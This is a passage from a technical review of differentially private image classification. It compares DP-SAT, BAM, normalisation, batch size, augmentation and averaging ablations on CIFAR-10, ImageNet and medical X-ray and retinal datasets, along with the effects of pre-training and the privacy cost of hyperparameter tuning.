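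A two-point gain from DP-SAT would also be surprising because its uphill move is so small. The previous step moved the weights by −ηg̃ₜ₋₁, so DP-SAT's temporary point lies between the current and previous weights. In the ε = 8 run, Hassanpour and colleagues used a learning rate of 4 and ρ = 0.05. With C = 1, the gradient noise has a length of about 1.21, so the previous step was at least 4.8 long and DP-SAT goes back only about 1% of the way. If the gradient changes steadily along that line, DP-SAT changes it by only about 1% as much as the previous step did.

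### Bias-aware minimisation

Knolle, Dorfman and colleagues (2023), in *Bias-Aware Minimisation*, also tested DP-SAT with most of the modern recipe, and found almost no benefit. Their own method, BAM, aims at clipping error directly. It adds a penalty on the length of each image's gradient:

loss for image i = ℓᵢ(w) + λ‖gᵢ‖.

Computing the gradient of this penalty exactly takes a lot of computation, so BAM approximates it with SAM's uphill step, taken separately for each image. It computes the image's gradient, moves the weights a distance λ along it, then computes the same image's gradient at the new point and clips this second gradient. No image affects another image's term, so the sensitivity remains C and the privacy accounting doesn't change. DP-SAM can't do this because its uphill direction mixes the whole batch. BAM needs about twice as many gradient computations as DP-SGD.

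They trained a nine-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and WRN-16-4 on ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. All three networks started from random weights.

| Dataset | ε | DP-SGD | DP-SAT | BAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 60.9% | 60.9% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 67.1% | 67.2% | 68.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 78.6% | 78.1% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 18.1% | 18.2% | 18.5% |
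| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 24.9% | 24.9% | 25.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 40.3% | 40.1% | 40.8% |
| ImageNet32 | 10 | 15.0% | 14.7% | 20.7% |

BAM's gains on CIFAR, averaged over three runs, are consistent but small, and some are within the spread between runs. The gain of almost six points on ImageNet32 would be important if it replicated, but it comes from a single run after a very small search over settings.

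BAM reduced the measured clipping bias on CIFAR-10, while DP-SAT did not change it. Shorter gradients lower the largest possible bias, but Knolle and colleagues make a stronger claim in their supporting proof, that shortening any one image's gradient reduces the bias itself. This is not always true. If two images have gradients +3 and −3 and C = 1, the true sum and the clipped sum are both zero, so there is no bias. Shortening the first gradient to +1 changes the true sum to −2 but leaves the clipped sum at zero, which introduces a bias.

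They also checked DP-SAT's uphill direction, which is the previous noisy gradient. In these runs it pointed very slightly against the current gradient, so the step went slightly downhill instead of toward the worst nearby point. Park and colleagues had reported a similarity of 0.26 between successive gradients, where 1 means the same direction, but they measured it before adding noise. Noise alone can cause the reversal. It pushes the weights one way and the loss pulls them back, so the next gradient tends to oppose the previous noise.

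### Are private models too sharp in the first place?

The case for flat-minimum methods would be stronger if private training led to sharper regions of the loss surface than ordinary training. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *Make Landscape Flatter in Differentially Private Federated Learning* that it tends to do so in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. They propose another private form of SAM to counter this.

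Hussain and Fang (2025), in *Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy*, measured sharpness at every step and mostly found the opposite. They started from the observation that in ordinary full-batch training, sharpness rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there, although simple theory predicts that training should diverge. They trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images for up to 5,000 steps, with and without privacy, at four learning rates.

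At the three lower learning rates, sharpness in the private runs rose slowly and stayed below the non-private level, and models trained with more noise were flatter. At the highest rate, sharpness levelled off close to the threshold at ε = 16 and above it at ε = 32 and 64. Clipping might explain the values above the threshold, since it shortens the steps and so acts like a lower learning rate, which has a higher threshold. With Adam, every private run stayed below the corresponding threshold.

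The private runs were also learning much more slowly, so they may not have reached the sharp regions yet. Hussain and Fang suggest this explanation, which would reconcile their results with reports of sharp private models. It would also mean flatness can be a sign of unfinished training.

This was a course project with one clipping norm and far weaker privacy budgets than the CIFAR-10 comparisons above. It also reported an odd result without privacy, where sharpness at the highest learning rate settled near 40, twice the threshold of 20. The study doesn't establish how sharp a well-trained WRN-16-4 is at ε = 8, but it does show that private training doesn't always make a model sharper, and that the flattest of several private models can be the one that has learned least.

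There is little direct evidence that DP-SAT finds flatter regions. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues measured a sharpness of 137.2 after DP-SGD and 130.3 after DP-SAT, a reduction of 5%. DPlis reduced sharpness more, from 564 to 341, but on a different measure, the highest loss within a small box around the weights. Both methods may therefore have some effect on flatness, but neither comparison shows that flatness caused the gain in accuracy. DP-SAT also reached a lower training loss than DP-SGD, so it may simply have fitted the data better.

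### Why weight decay, dropout and label smoothing usually go

Private models mainly need to fit their training data better, and the usual regularisers work against this. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Dropout sets a random share of the network's internal signals to zero. Label smoothing softens the target, for example from 100% cat to 91% cat and 1% for each of the nine other classes. Stochastic depth skips random residual blocks during training. All four limit how closely a network can fit its training images, which helps when it would otherwise memorise them.

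None of the four methods raises ε, because weight decay uses only the weights and the other three change how the program computes an image's gradient before clipping. But private models have little overfitting to reduce. With their full recipe at ε = 8, De and colleagues reached 81.5% accuracy on the training images and 79.7% on the validation images. A regulariser that closed this gap without lowering training accuracy would add 1.8 points to validation accuracy. The model still gets 18.5% of its training images wrong, so there is far more to gain from better fitting.

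In their CIFAR-10 experiments, weight decay and dropout lowered both training and validation accuracy. They note that Tramèr and Boneh saw much the same in 2021. Dropout probably lowers accuracy the same way single-copy augmentation does, by making each gradient more random. For ImageNet they removed all four regularisers at once, so that result doesn't show how much label smoothing or stochastic depth would have lowered accuracy. As a general rule, they prefer techniques that reach high training accuracy in fewer steps, because under DP-SGD better training accuracy usually carries over to new images.

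They mention one exception, Anil and colleagues (2021), who found that weight decay improved BERT, a language model, when they trained it with a private version of Adam. A plausible reason is that weight decay limits the growth in the weights caused by privacy noise, rather than reducing overfitting. In the WRN-16-4 run at ε = 8, with a learning rate of 4, noise alone would move the weights a distance of about 240 in 2,468 steps. In a layer followed by normalisation, the overall scale of the weights doesn't affect the output, but a step of a given length changes large weights proportionally less, so learning slows down as they grow. De and colleagues' networks also contain normalisation, yet weight decay made them worse, so the optimiser or the length of training probably matters as well.

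## How much accuracy does each technique recover, and does the generalisation gap shrink?

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, the techniques described so far raise a private classifier's accuracy from about 50% to about 80%. Two studies added the techniques one at a time, in the same order, and measured the network after each addition (an ablation). Both found a similar total gain, due mainly to a better fit to the training images, but they differ on which techniques matter most and whether the generalisation gap shrinks.

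### The two ablations

De and colleagues used their larger CIFAR-10 network, the 40-layer WRN-40-4. They set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images for validation and trained on the rest. At each stage they tuned the learning rate and the noise multiplier σ on the validation images. The baseline used batches of 256, with no normalisation or augmentation.

Hassanpour and colleagues trained the 16-layer WRN-16-4 and measured accuracy on the official test images. They added DP-SAT as a sixth technique. Both teams report medians of five runs.

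| Technique added | De: training | De: validation | De: gap | Hassanpour: test | Hassanpour: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 51.2% | 50.8% | 0.4 | 49.47% | 3.76 |
| Group normalisation | 67.9% | 66.3% | 1.6 | 54.96% | 2.48 |
| Larger batch (4,096) | 73.4% | 70.0% | 3.4 | 73.76% | 2.24 |
| Weight standardisation | 74.7% | 71.2% | 3.5 | 74.37% | 2.17 |
| Augmentation multiplicity (K = 16) | 79.4% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 78.14% | 2.11 |
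| Parameter averaging | 81.5% | 79.7% | 1.8 | 79.06% | 2.05 |
| DP-SAT | – | – | – | 81.11% | 1.94 |

The total gains are 28.9 and 31.6 points. If WRN-40-4 reaches 95% accuracy with ordinary training, the first gain recovers about two-thirds of the accuracy lost to private training.

The teams credit different techniques with most of the gain. Normalisation added 15.5 points for the 40-layer network but only 5.5 for the 16-layer one. Depth probably explains much of this difference, because without normalisation the signals grow at every residual block, and the deeper network has 18 blocks while the shallower one has six.

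The larger batch added 3.7 points in De and colleagues' study and 18.8 in Hassanpour and colleagues'. Tuning may explain the difference. Hassanpour and colleagues list one learning rate and one σ for each privacy budget, chosen for large batches. If they also used these settings for the small-batch rows, part of the 18.8 points comes from removing a mismatch between settings and batch size, which De and colleagues' tuning would have avoided.

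### The wider design of the second study

Hassanpour and colleagues repeated the sequence without differential privacy and on several other datasets, because they also wanted to measure membership leakage and bias. They trained the non-private networks with small batches (32 images for CIFAR-10 and 64 for CIFAR-100) and stopped training early to prevent overfitting.

The CIFAR-100 experiments fine-tuned WRN-28-10, a larger network pretrained on ImageNet, so only the CIFAR-10 results come from training from scratch. On CIFAR-100, private accuracy rose from 41.4% to 83.8%, and non-private accuracy from 67.6% to 91.1%.

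The bias experiments use CIFAR-10S, a version of CIFAR-10 in which colour is linked to class. In five of the classes, 95% of the training images are in colour and 5% are in greyscale. The other five classes have the opposite proportions, so the dataset is half colour and half grey overall. A network can then learn, for example, that a grey picture is probably a truck. Each network was tested on a colour copy and a grey copy of the same test images, which shows how much colour alone changes its answers. CIFAR-100S does the same with 100 classes, and a milder version uses a 75% to 25% split.

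They also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits labelled with attributes such as "smiling". Many of these attributes are more common in one sex than the other. They analysed 34 attributes, again with the pre-trained WRN-28-10.

The techniques also helped on the skewed data. Averaged over the two test copies, private accuracy rose from 53.7% to 65.3% on CIFAR-10S and from 19.3% to 37.3% on CIFAR-100S. The private baseline unexpectedly scored higher on CIFAR-10S (53.7%) than on ordinary CIFAR-10 (49.5%), although a misleading link between colour and class should make the task harder. The difference is about four times its standard error, so the two sets of runs probably differed in something besides colour.

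### Fitting the training images or generalising from them?

Each gain in the ablations splits into two parts, a rise in training accuracy and a fall in the generalisation gap.

In the ablation by De and colleagues, training accuracy rose by 30.3 points and the generalisation gap widened by 1.4, so the 28.9-point gain in test accuracy came entirely from better fitting. For Hassanpour and colleagues, adding the gap to the test accuracy gives training accuracies of 53.2% at the start and 83.1% at the end. Better fitting therefore accounts for 29.8 of the 31.6 points gained in test accuracy, and the narrower gap accounts for the other 1.8. Both studies indicate that private training on CIFAR-10 loses accuracy mainly because it fails to fit the training images.

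Augmentation is a partial exception. When De and colleagues added it, training accuracy rose by 4.7 points and the gap narrowed by 2.5, so about a third of the 7.2-point gain in validation accuracy came from better generalisation. The larger batch widened the gap, raising training accuracy by 5.5 points but validation accuracy by only 3.7. This makes sense because a less noisy gradient also carries more detail about individual images, some of which doesn't help the model classify new ones. Augmentation makes such detail harder to learn.

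Better training can widen the generalisation gap. The baseline gap was only 0.4 points because the network had learned too little to overfit much.

The CIFAR-100 figures of Hassanpour and colleagues look different. With all six techniques, training accuracy works out at 93.9% for the private network and 96.0% for the non-private one. That difference is only 2.1 points, compared with 7.3 points on the test images. If the figures are right, most of the accuracy still lost on CIFAR-100 is lost because the private network generalises less well. This is possible, since a pre-trained network can fit a training set with only 500 images per class fairly easily, even with noise. However, the conclusion depends on the gap measurements, which there are reasons to doubt.

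### Why do the gap measurements disagree?

De and colleagues found that the larger batch widened the gap from 1.6 to 3.4 points, while Hassanpour and colleagues found that it narrowed the gap from 2.48 to 2.24. The difference in network depth may explain part of this disagreement, but it can't explain all of it. De and colleagues also trained WRN-16-4, the network Hassanpour and colleagues used, with batches from 256 to 16,384, and the gap still grew with batch size.

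The two teams may have measured slightly different things. Hassanpour and colleagues define the gap as the difference between training and validation accuracy, but the accuracies they list beside it come from the test set. If the validation images were easier or harder than the test images, the training accuracies calculated above would be slightly wrong. The error would shift all the gaps in a column by similar amounts, though, so it wouldn't turn a rise into a fall.

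Tuning could affect the generalisation gap, because a small-batch run with unsuitable settings may pass through the data many more times than a well-tuned one and so have more chances to learn individual images. This might explain why one baseline has a gap of 0.4 points and the other 3.76, although both are about 50% accurate. This explanation is a guess without the settings for the early rows.

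Random error also makes the smaller changes hard to interpret. From weight standardisation onwards, the gap on private CIFAR-10 falls by 0.07, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.11 points at successive steps. On a test set of 10,000 images, 0.07 points is seven images, while accuracy in the same rows varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.8 points. Yet the gap falls at all six steps on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without privacy. A fall in all 24 cases is surprising unless the gap varies much less between runs than accuracy does.

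A duplicated measurement suggests that the gap isn't that stable. Hassanpour and colleagues report the non-private CIFAR-10 baseline with only group normalisation added twice, once as the first step of a sequence and once as a technique applied alone. The accuracy is 76.08% in both places, but the gap is 0.96 in one and 1.08 in the other. This 0.12-point difference is larger than any of the four falls just listed for private training.

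Their comparison with non-private training is also unusual. Privacy normally limits overfitting, but their final gap on CIFAR-10 is 1.94 points with privacy and 0.26 without it. They attribute the larger private gaps to noise, because it lowers accuracy. But noise lowers training accuracy too, so it explains why private models are less accurate, not why their gaps are larger. The non-private gap implies a training accuracy of 92.6% and a test accuracy of 92.3%, which is very little overfitting for a network of this size, even with early stopping. Mokhtari and colleagues saw the more usual pattern. They had to stop non-private training early to avoid overfitting, and observed no overfitting in private training.

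De and colleagues' result for batch size is more convincing because the change is larger and a separate series of runs on another network supports it. Augmentation narrowed the gap by 2.5 points in their study, which is also large compared with the variation between runs, but this result comes from one network at one privacy budget. The changes they saw with weight standardisation and parameter averaging are too small to interpret. In the other study, it is safer to conclude that the gap stayed near two points over the later steps than that each technique reduced it.

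### Alone and in combination

Hassanpour and colleagues also added each technique to the bare baseline on its own. On private CIFAR-10:

| Technique | Gain alone | Gain in sequence | Gap when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group normalisation | 5.49 | 5.49 | 2.48 |
| Larger batch | 19.45 | 18.80 | 1.93 |
| Weight standardisation | 2.95 | 0.61 | 2.26 |
| Augmentation multiplicity | 4.91 | 3.77 | 2.41 |
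| Parameter averaging | 1.50 | 0.92 | 3.18 |
| DP-SAT | 1.82 | 2.05 | 2.28 |
| Sum | 36.12 | 31.64 | – |

The separate gains add up to 36.1 points, but the combined gain was 31.6, so some of the techniques' effects evidently overlap. Weight standardisation accounts for about half of the shortfall, probably because group normalisation already keeps the network's signals in range. Parameter averaging has less noise to remove once the batch is large. The overlap was greater on CIFAR-10S, where the separate gains totalled 18.0 points and the combined gain was 11.6.

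The gaps in the last column also depend on the order in which the techniques are added. The larger batch alone gave a gap of 1.93 points, practically the same as all six techniques together, and the larger batch with group normalisation gave 2.24. If the larger batch had been added first, the gap would have fallen sharply and then risen, instead of declining steadily as it does in the published table.

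An ablation run in only one order therefore can't establish a fixed effect on accuracy for any technique. Hassanpour and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try other orders or partial combinations. In their sequence, it is unclear even whether weight standardisation helped or hurt accuracy. By Bao and Bindschaedler's rule of thumb, detecting a gain of 0.61 points with this much variation would take about 21 paired runs, and there were five. De and colleagues' gain of 1.2 points would take about eight to detect.

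The gains depend on the starting network as much as on the order of the techniques. Mokhtari and colleagues applied the same sequence at ε = 3 to a small network trained on ScatterNet features, which come from fixed mathematical filters that need no training data. On CIFAR-10, normalisation raised accuracy from 55.2% to 68.3%, and the later techniques added less than a point at best. The larger batch lowered accuracy to 66.5%, but it also meant fewer training steps because the researchers kept the number of passes through the data fixed. Parameter averaging lowered accuracy by about a point.

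The techniques also improve accuracy without privacy, so only part of their benefit comes from narrowing the gap between private and non-private training. In the CIFAR-10 runs of Hassanpour and colleagues, they raised non-private accuracy from 71.1% to 92.3%. The private model's accuracy gap to that best non-private network fell from 42.8 points to 11.2. But when neither model used the techniques, the gap was only 21.7 points. About two-thirds of the apparent recovery is therefore an improvement that non-private training needed too.

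### The best results without outside data

Hassanpour and colleagues reached 81.11% with WRN-16-4, ahead of the 79.5% that De and colleagues reached with the same network at ε = 8. (The lead may be larger, since De and colleagues give 79.5% in their results table but 78.7% in the text.) Hassanpour and colleagues call their result a new milestone, but De and colleagues had already reached 81.4% with the larger WRN-40-4, using batches of 16,384 and 32 copies of each image. The 0.3-point difference is no larger than the variation between runs, so the smaller network did about as well with much less computation.

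De and colleagues note that, shortly after their paper appeared in 2022, Klause and colleagues surpassed both figures, reaching 82.5% by adding an extra normalisation step, ScaleNorm, to the same recipe.

*Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (Tang et al., 2023) goes further by changing the starting weights. Its method, DP-RandP, first trains the network on images generated by a random process. The method counts as training without outside data because these images include no photographs of anyone, although the network no longer starts from random weights. Mokhtari and colleagues call it the best method on CIFAR-10 without public data. They also run a public leaderboard that records the privacy budget, accountant and public data behind each result. Entries count as unverified until someone reproduces them and checks any new privacy proof.

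More recent papers mostly propose new ways of using the noisy gradient, and few of them start from the full recipe:

| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | ImageNet, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| De and colleagues, best network | 56.8% | 81.4% | 32.4% |
| Klause and colleagues, ScaleNorm | – | 82.5% | – |
| Hassanpour and colleagues, DP-SAT | 45.9% | 81.1% | – |
| TP-TopK | 64.4% | 72.8% | – |
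| DP-MicroAdam | – | 71.4% | 38.1% |
| Sander and colleagues | – | – | 39.2% |

TP-TopK, from *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026), uses fewer gradient coordinates. It is much more accurate than De and colleagues' networks at ε = 1 but much less accurate at ε = 8. Methods that learn a limited amount quickly tend to do best under strict privacy budgets. Tramèr and Boneh's ScatterNet models showed the same pattern in 2021, reaching 60.3% accuracy at ε = 1 but at most about 71% even without privacy.

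Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers (2025) introduced DP-MicroAdam, a private version of the Adam optimiser. At each step it selects roughly the largest 1% of entries in the noisy gradient and stores the rest for later steps, all of which is post-processing. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, it beat the team's own DP-SGD runs by 0.4 points, but those runs reached only 71.0% accuracy, while De and colleagues had reached 79.5% with the same network.

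The same caution applies to *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor, 2026). Their method treats each layer's noisy gradient as a matrix, keeps its directions and makes them equally strong. This helps only when the true directions are still visible through the noise, and otherwise hurts. They report a gain of 20.9% over DP-SGD on one large network. But their best CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 4 is 50.3%, against 73.5% for De and colleagues, so these experiments can't show whether the method would improve a well-tuned recipe.

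Sander and colleagues reached 39.2% on ImageNet in 2022, which is still close to the best result, and Hudişteanu and colleagues treat it as the record. Hudişteanu and colleagues reached 38.1% with little tuning and the small WRN-16-4, though training took 8.5 days on eight graphics processors. Tang and colleagues also claim the best from-scratch accuracy on ImageNet, while Shanmugam and colleagues attribute the record to DiSK, a method that filters the noisy gradients over time. The record is therefore at least 39.2%. An ordinary 50-layer residual network reaches about 76% without privacy, so private training still loses well over 30 points on ImageNet, unless one of the disputed results is far higher.

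### Higher figures with weaker guarantees

In *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026) report much higher CIFAR-10 accuracy, reaching 83.0% at ε = 1 and 88.6% at ε = 8 from random weights. Their method protects the images but treats the labels as public, although in a medical dataset the label may be the diagnosis. They acknowledge that DP-SGD gives strictly stronger protection. Their results shouldn't be ranked with those from methods that also protect labels, and neither should the 78.4% at ε = 4 that they cite from Monir and Ghinita, who also leave the labels unprotected.

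Their privacy proof has a more serious problem. The method adds randomness to the network's class probabilities for each image, then calculates the gradient from the randomised probabilities. The gradient with respect to the weights also depends on the image itself, so Rao and colleagues are wrong to treat this last calculation as post-processing that uses only the randomised probabilities and the public labels. In a classifier with a single layer, where each class score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the gradient for one class is the image multiplied by a number, and the randomness changes only that number. With one image in the batch, anyone who saw the gradient could recover the image, except for its brightness and contrast. The proof therefore doesn't establish the stated ε, even for the images alone.

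## Do the gains hold on medical images and pre-trained models?

Almost all the gains described so far were measured on small photographs of everyday objects. Mokhtari and colleagues tried the same techniques, in the same order, on two kinds of medical image. Normalisation usually helped a lot. Larger batches, augmentation multiplicity and weight averaging mostly changed the results by less than a point, sometimes for the worse.

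### The test on X-rays and retinal photographs

CheXpert contains 224,316 chest X-rays from 64,540 patients, labelled for five conditions such as an enlarged heart. EyePACS has 35,126 training photographs of the retina, graded from 0 to 4 for damage caused by diabetes. The metric for both is AUC, given here in per cent, so random guessing scores 50.

Mokhtari and colleagues trained small classifiers on features from fixed extractors. One extractor was ScatterNet, which uses handcrafted filters, and the classifier trained on its features was a small convolutional network. The other three were vision transformers pre-trained with CLIP, a method that learns to match web images to their captions. These were ViT-B/16, the larger ViT-G/14, and CLIPA, a version of ViT-G/14 trained on a different web collection. The researchers trained two classifiers separately on each transformer's features, a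 single linear layer and a two-layer network, which makes seven settings per medical dataset.

All runs below used ε = 3 and 20 passes through the data. Each result gives the mean and standard deviation of three runs, and each column adds a technique to the previous column.

| Images | Classifier | Start | Normalisation | Larger batch | Augmentation | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS | ScatterNet, convolutional | 57.10 ± 0.38 | 66.35 ± 0.12 | 66.24 ± 0.23 | 65.69 ± 0.42 | 66.65 ± 0.16 |
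| EyePACS | ViT-G/14, linear | 66.54 ± 0.04 | 72.04 ± 0.03 | 71.59 ± 0.24 | 71.45 ± 0.37 | 71.29 ± 0.17 |
| EyePACS | CLIPA, linear | 63.88 ± 0.08 | 73.02 ± 0.20 | 68.50 ± 0.07 | 68.37 ± 0.05 | 70.94 ± 0.00 |
| CheXpert | ScatterNet, convolutional | 79.15 ± 0.26 | 80.99 ± 0.08 | 81.54 ± 0.34 | 81.41 ± 0.30 | 82.24 ± 0.22 |
| CheXpert | ViT-G/14, linear | 79.32 ± 0.08 | 81.60 ± 0.01 | 81.76 ± 0.05 | 82.04 ± 0.14 | 82.01 ± 0.05 |
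| CheXpert | CLIPA, linear | 72.39 ± 0.07 | 77.34 ± 1.10 | 80.17 ± 0.08 | 80.38 ± 1.50 | 80.34 ± 0.15 |

Normalisation raised AUC in all seven EyePACS settings, by 1.7 to 9.3 points, and in five of the seven CheXpert settings, by 0.7 to 5.0 points. In the other two CheXpert settings, even the best form of normalisation was 0.2 to 0.3 points worse than none. Some of the best results came from normalising with the mean and variance of each channel over the whole training set. Unlike group normalisation, this uses some of the privacy budget, because those statistics need added noise.

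Raising the batch size from 1,024 to 4,096 helped in five of the seven CheXpert settings, although Mokhtari and colleagues give the proportion as 80%. The gain was almost 3 points with CLIPA and less than 0.6 elsewhere. On EyePACS, the larger batch lowered AUC in at least five of the seven settings. Weight standardisation applies only to the ScatterNet networks, where it added 0.6 points on CheXpert and subtracted 0.4 on EyePACS.

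The apparent effect of augmentation depends on which earlier result it is compared with. In their augmentation table, Mokhtari and colleagues compare each result with the best earlier one, which often came from the smaller batch. By that measure, augmentation lowers the linear CLIPA classifier's result by 4.7 points on EyePACS and raises both CLIPA classifiers' results by more than 3 points on CheXpert. But most of those changes had already appeared when only the batch size changed. They say they dropped techniques that didn't help, yet the EyePACS results with augmentation are all so close to the large-batch results that they probably kept the larger batch. Compared with the large-batch results, augmentation changed no EyePACS result by more than 0.14 points. It raised six of the seven CheXpert results by at most 0.35 points and lowered the ScatterNet result by 0.7.

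Averaging raised AUC in four settings on EyePACS and three on CheXpert. The largest gain, 2.6 points for CLIPA on EyePACS, has a reported spread of exactly zero, which is implausible for three separate noisy runs. On CIFAR-10, averaging lowered accuracy in all three settings tested.

### Why did the later techniques do so little?

Mokhtari and colleagues attribute the different effects of batch size to dataset size. With 20 passes and batches of 4,096, training takes about 1,095 steps on CheXpert but only 172 on EyePACS. They used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, so a weight could move by roughly 0.001 per step and not much more than 0.17 in the whole EyePACS run. The EyePACS classifiers had therefore probably not finished learning. Larger batches did help the ScatterNet model on EyePACS when it was trained for more passes, which supports this explanation.

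The total-noise rule of Sander and colleagues suggests another reason. With the number of passes fixed, a batch four times as large needs twice the σ for the same ε. The noise per step halves, but there are only a quarter as many steps, so the total signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. A larger batch then helps only if σ started below the privacy wall of about 2. For batches of 1,024, the rule gives σ of about 0.6 on CheXpert and 1.3 on EyePACS. The true values must be somewhat higher, because the rule fails in this range, but CheXpert clearly had more to gain. De and colleagues avoided this problem by retuning the learning rate, σ and the number of steps for each batch size.

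The later techniques also have less to improve when only a small classifier is trained. A linear layer on ViT-G/14's 1,280 features has about 6,400 weights, compared with 2.7 million in WRN-16-4. At the same σ and batch size, its noise vector is about 20 times shorter, so weight averaging has less noise to remove. A pre-trained transformer also probably gives nearly the same features for all the copies of an image, so augmentation multiplicity has little variation to average out. The ScatterNet networks, which had convolutions to train, gained 0.8 to 1.0 points from weight averaging on the medical images. But the same kind of network lost 1.1 points on CIFAR-10, so this can't be the whole explanation.

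The augmentations may be unsuitable for medical images. Mokhtari and colleagues used the same padding, random crops and horizontal flips as on CIFAR-10, and they suggest trying augmentations designed for each dataset. Flips are probably not the main problem. They should do more harm on CheXpert than on EyePACS, because a flipped chest X-ray shows the heart on the wrong side, while a flipped left retina looks much like a right one. However, augmentation did slightly better on CheXpert.

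They used four or eight copies per image, rather than the 16 that De and colleagues recommend, to limit computation. This is unlikely to matter much, because four copies remove 75% of the variance between copies and eight remove 87.5%, and in most of the medical settings eight did no better than four.

The largest limitation is that they didn't test the sequence of techniques while training all the layers of a deep network, the setting in which De and colleagues found their gains. Their results are good evidence that the later techniques add little to a small classifier on fixed features, but much weaker evidence about how those techniques would affect a Wide-ResNet trained on X-rays.

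### What pre-training leaves to recover

Pre-training on public images removes most of the accuracy loss that these techniques are meant to reduce. After pre-training on ImageNet, De and colleagues' network reached 94.7% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, against 56.8% for their best network trained from scratch. Training only the last layer reached 93.1%. Raising ε from 1 to 8 added 24.6 points when training from scratch but only 2 points after pre-training. On ImageNet, a network pre-trained on four billion labelled web images reached 86.7% at ε = 8 and 88.5% without privacy, so better private training could recover at most 1.8 points.

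How much pre-training helps on medical images depends on the dataset. At ε = 3, pre-training on ImageNet raised the AUC of Mokhtari and colleagues' Wide-ResNet from 56.5 to 79.2 on EyePACS, but only from 77.8 to 79.4 on CheXpert, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The ScatterNet network in the table above, which used no public images, scored 82.2 on CheXpert.

Berrada, De and colleagues did much better on CheXpert in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023). They pre-trained a network with 72 million weights on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million photographs, and then fine-tuned it privately. AUC was 86.3 at ε = 1 and 89.2 at ε = 8, against 90.0 without privacy. They credit four things, in order of importance: keeping signals in range without batch normalisation, very large batches, careful tuning of σ, and parameter averaging. Three of these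 were also used on CIFAR-10, so they can evidently be part of a successful medical classifier, but the list does not include augmentation multiplicity.

The subject of the public images matters more as the privacy budget gets stricter. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, trained one network design from five sets of starting weights on 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. The pre-training X-rays came from a sixth dataset, MIMIC-CXR. These are their average AUCs:

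| Starting weights | ε ≤ 1 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.1 | 63.9 |
| ImageNet photographs, with labels | 66.8 | 84.6 |
| Web images, without labels | 73.2 | 85.7 |
| Chest X-rays, private pre-training | 77.2 | 84.4 |
| Chest X-rays, ordinary pre-training | 82.1 | 87.1 |

Pre-training on X-rays instead of ImageNet improved performance by 2.6 points without privacy and by 15.3 points at ε ≤ 1. A network that already recognises the features of an X-ray has less to learn from the noisy gradients.

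The training recipe still seems to matter after pre-training. Starting from ImageNet weights, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues lost 14.6 points on CheXpert when they moved from ordinary training to private training at ε ≤ 1, while Berrada and colleagues lost 3.6 at ε = 1. The two teams used different networks, pre-training sets and test images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the recipe's effect. The smaller drop does show that private training need not greatly reduce performance when the only public data are photographs.

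### Are the public images really public, and really different?

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, object to the way researchers use public pre-training. They point out that every class in CIFAR-10 is also a class in ImageNet. A network pre-trained on ImageNet has therefore already learned to recognise cats and ships, and private training only has to adapt it to smaller images. OpenAI's CLIP model reached 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without using any of the dataset's training images, which amounts to ε = 0. This is higher than the 94.7% that De and colleagues reached at ε = 1.

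Medical data may be much less like anything on the web. Without medical training, ViT-G/14 had an AUC of 59.1 on CheXpert and 50.7 on EyePACS, which is close to guessing. Its score on CIFAR-10 was 99.75%, which Mokhtari and colleagues report as accuracy but is probably an AUC, since their tables list AUCs of that size next to accuracies of about 94%. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini accept the results of Berrada and colleagues as evidence that pre-training can help with specialised images, but note that the comparison lacked a network trained privately from scratch. Mokhtari and colleagues' Wide-ResNet runs provide one such comparison, in which pre-training helped a lot on retinal images and only a little on X-rays.

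Their more serious objection is that private fine-tuning does not protect the people in the public pre-training data. Those people may have posted a photograph for one purpose only, or somebody else may have posted it without asking them. ImageNet includes pictures of children and nudity. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini give the example of GPT-2, a language model that memorised a man's telephone number from a public document. A company could fine-tune it on customers' messages at ε = 0.1, truthfully call the fine-tuning private, and still reveal his number. They also worry that the most accurate pre-trained models are too large for personal devices, so users have to send their images to a company's servers.

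The objection is stronger for pre-training on hospital X-rays, so Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also pre-trained with DP-SGD, which protects the patients in the pre-training data too. At ε ≤ 1, this scored 4.9 points lower than ordinary X-ray pre-training, but still higher than pre-training on either set of photographs. It is probably the most convincing answer so far for medical images, though it needs a second large collection of scans.

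### The privacy cost of tuning

Each added technique has settings to tune, such as the number of augmented copies, the averaging decay or the kind of normalisation. The reported ε usually excludes the privacy loss from tuning them on private data.

The chosen settings can themselves leak information. In *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, Papernot and Steinke (2021) tuned a simple classifier on 40 artificial points, then again after adding eight outliers. The best value of its one setting changed so much that anyone who saw it could tell whether the outliers were in the data.

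Making every tuning run private helps, but picking the best run still weakens the privacy guarantee. Suppose a run gives a poor model with probability p, and one image can change p by a factor of e^ε. The best of m runs is poor only if all m are poor, which has probability pᵐ. The image can change this probability by a factor of e^(mε), so in the worst case 20 runs at ε = 3 have a total ε of 60.

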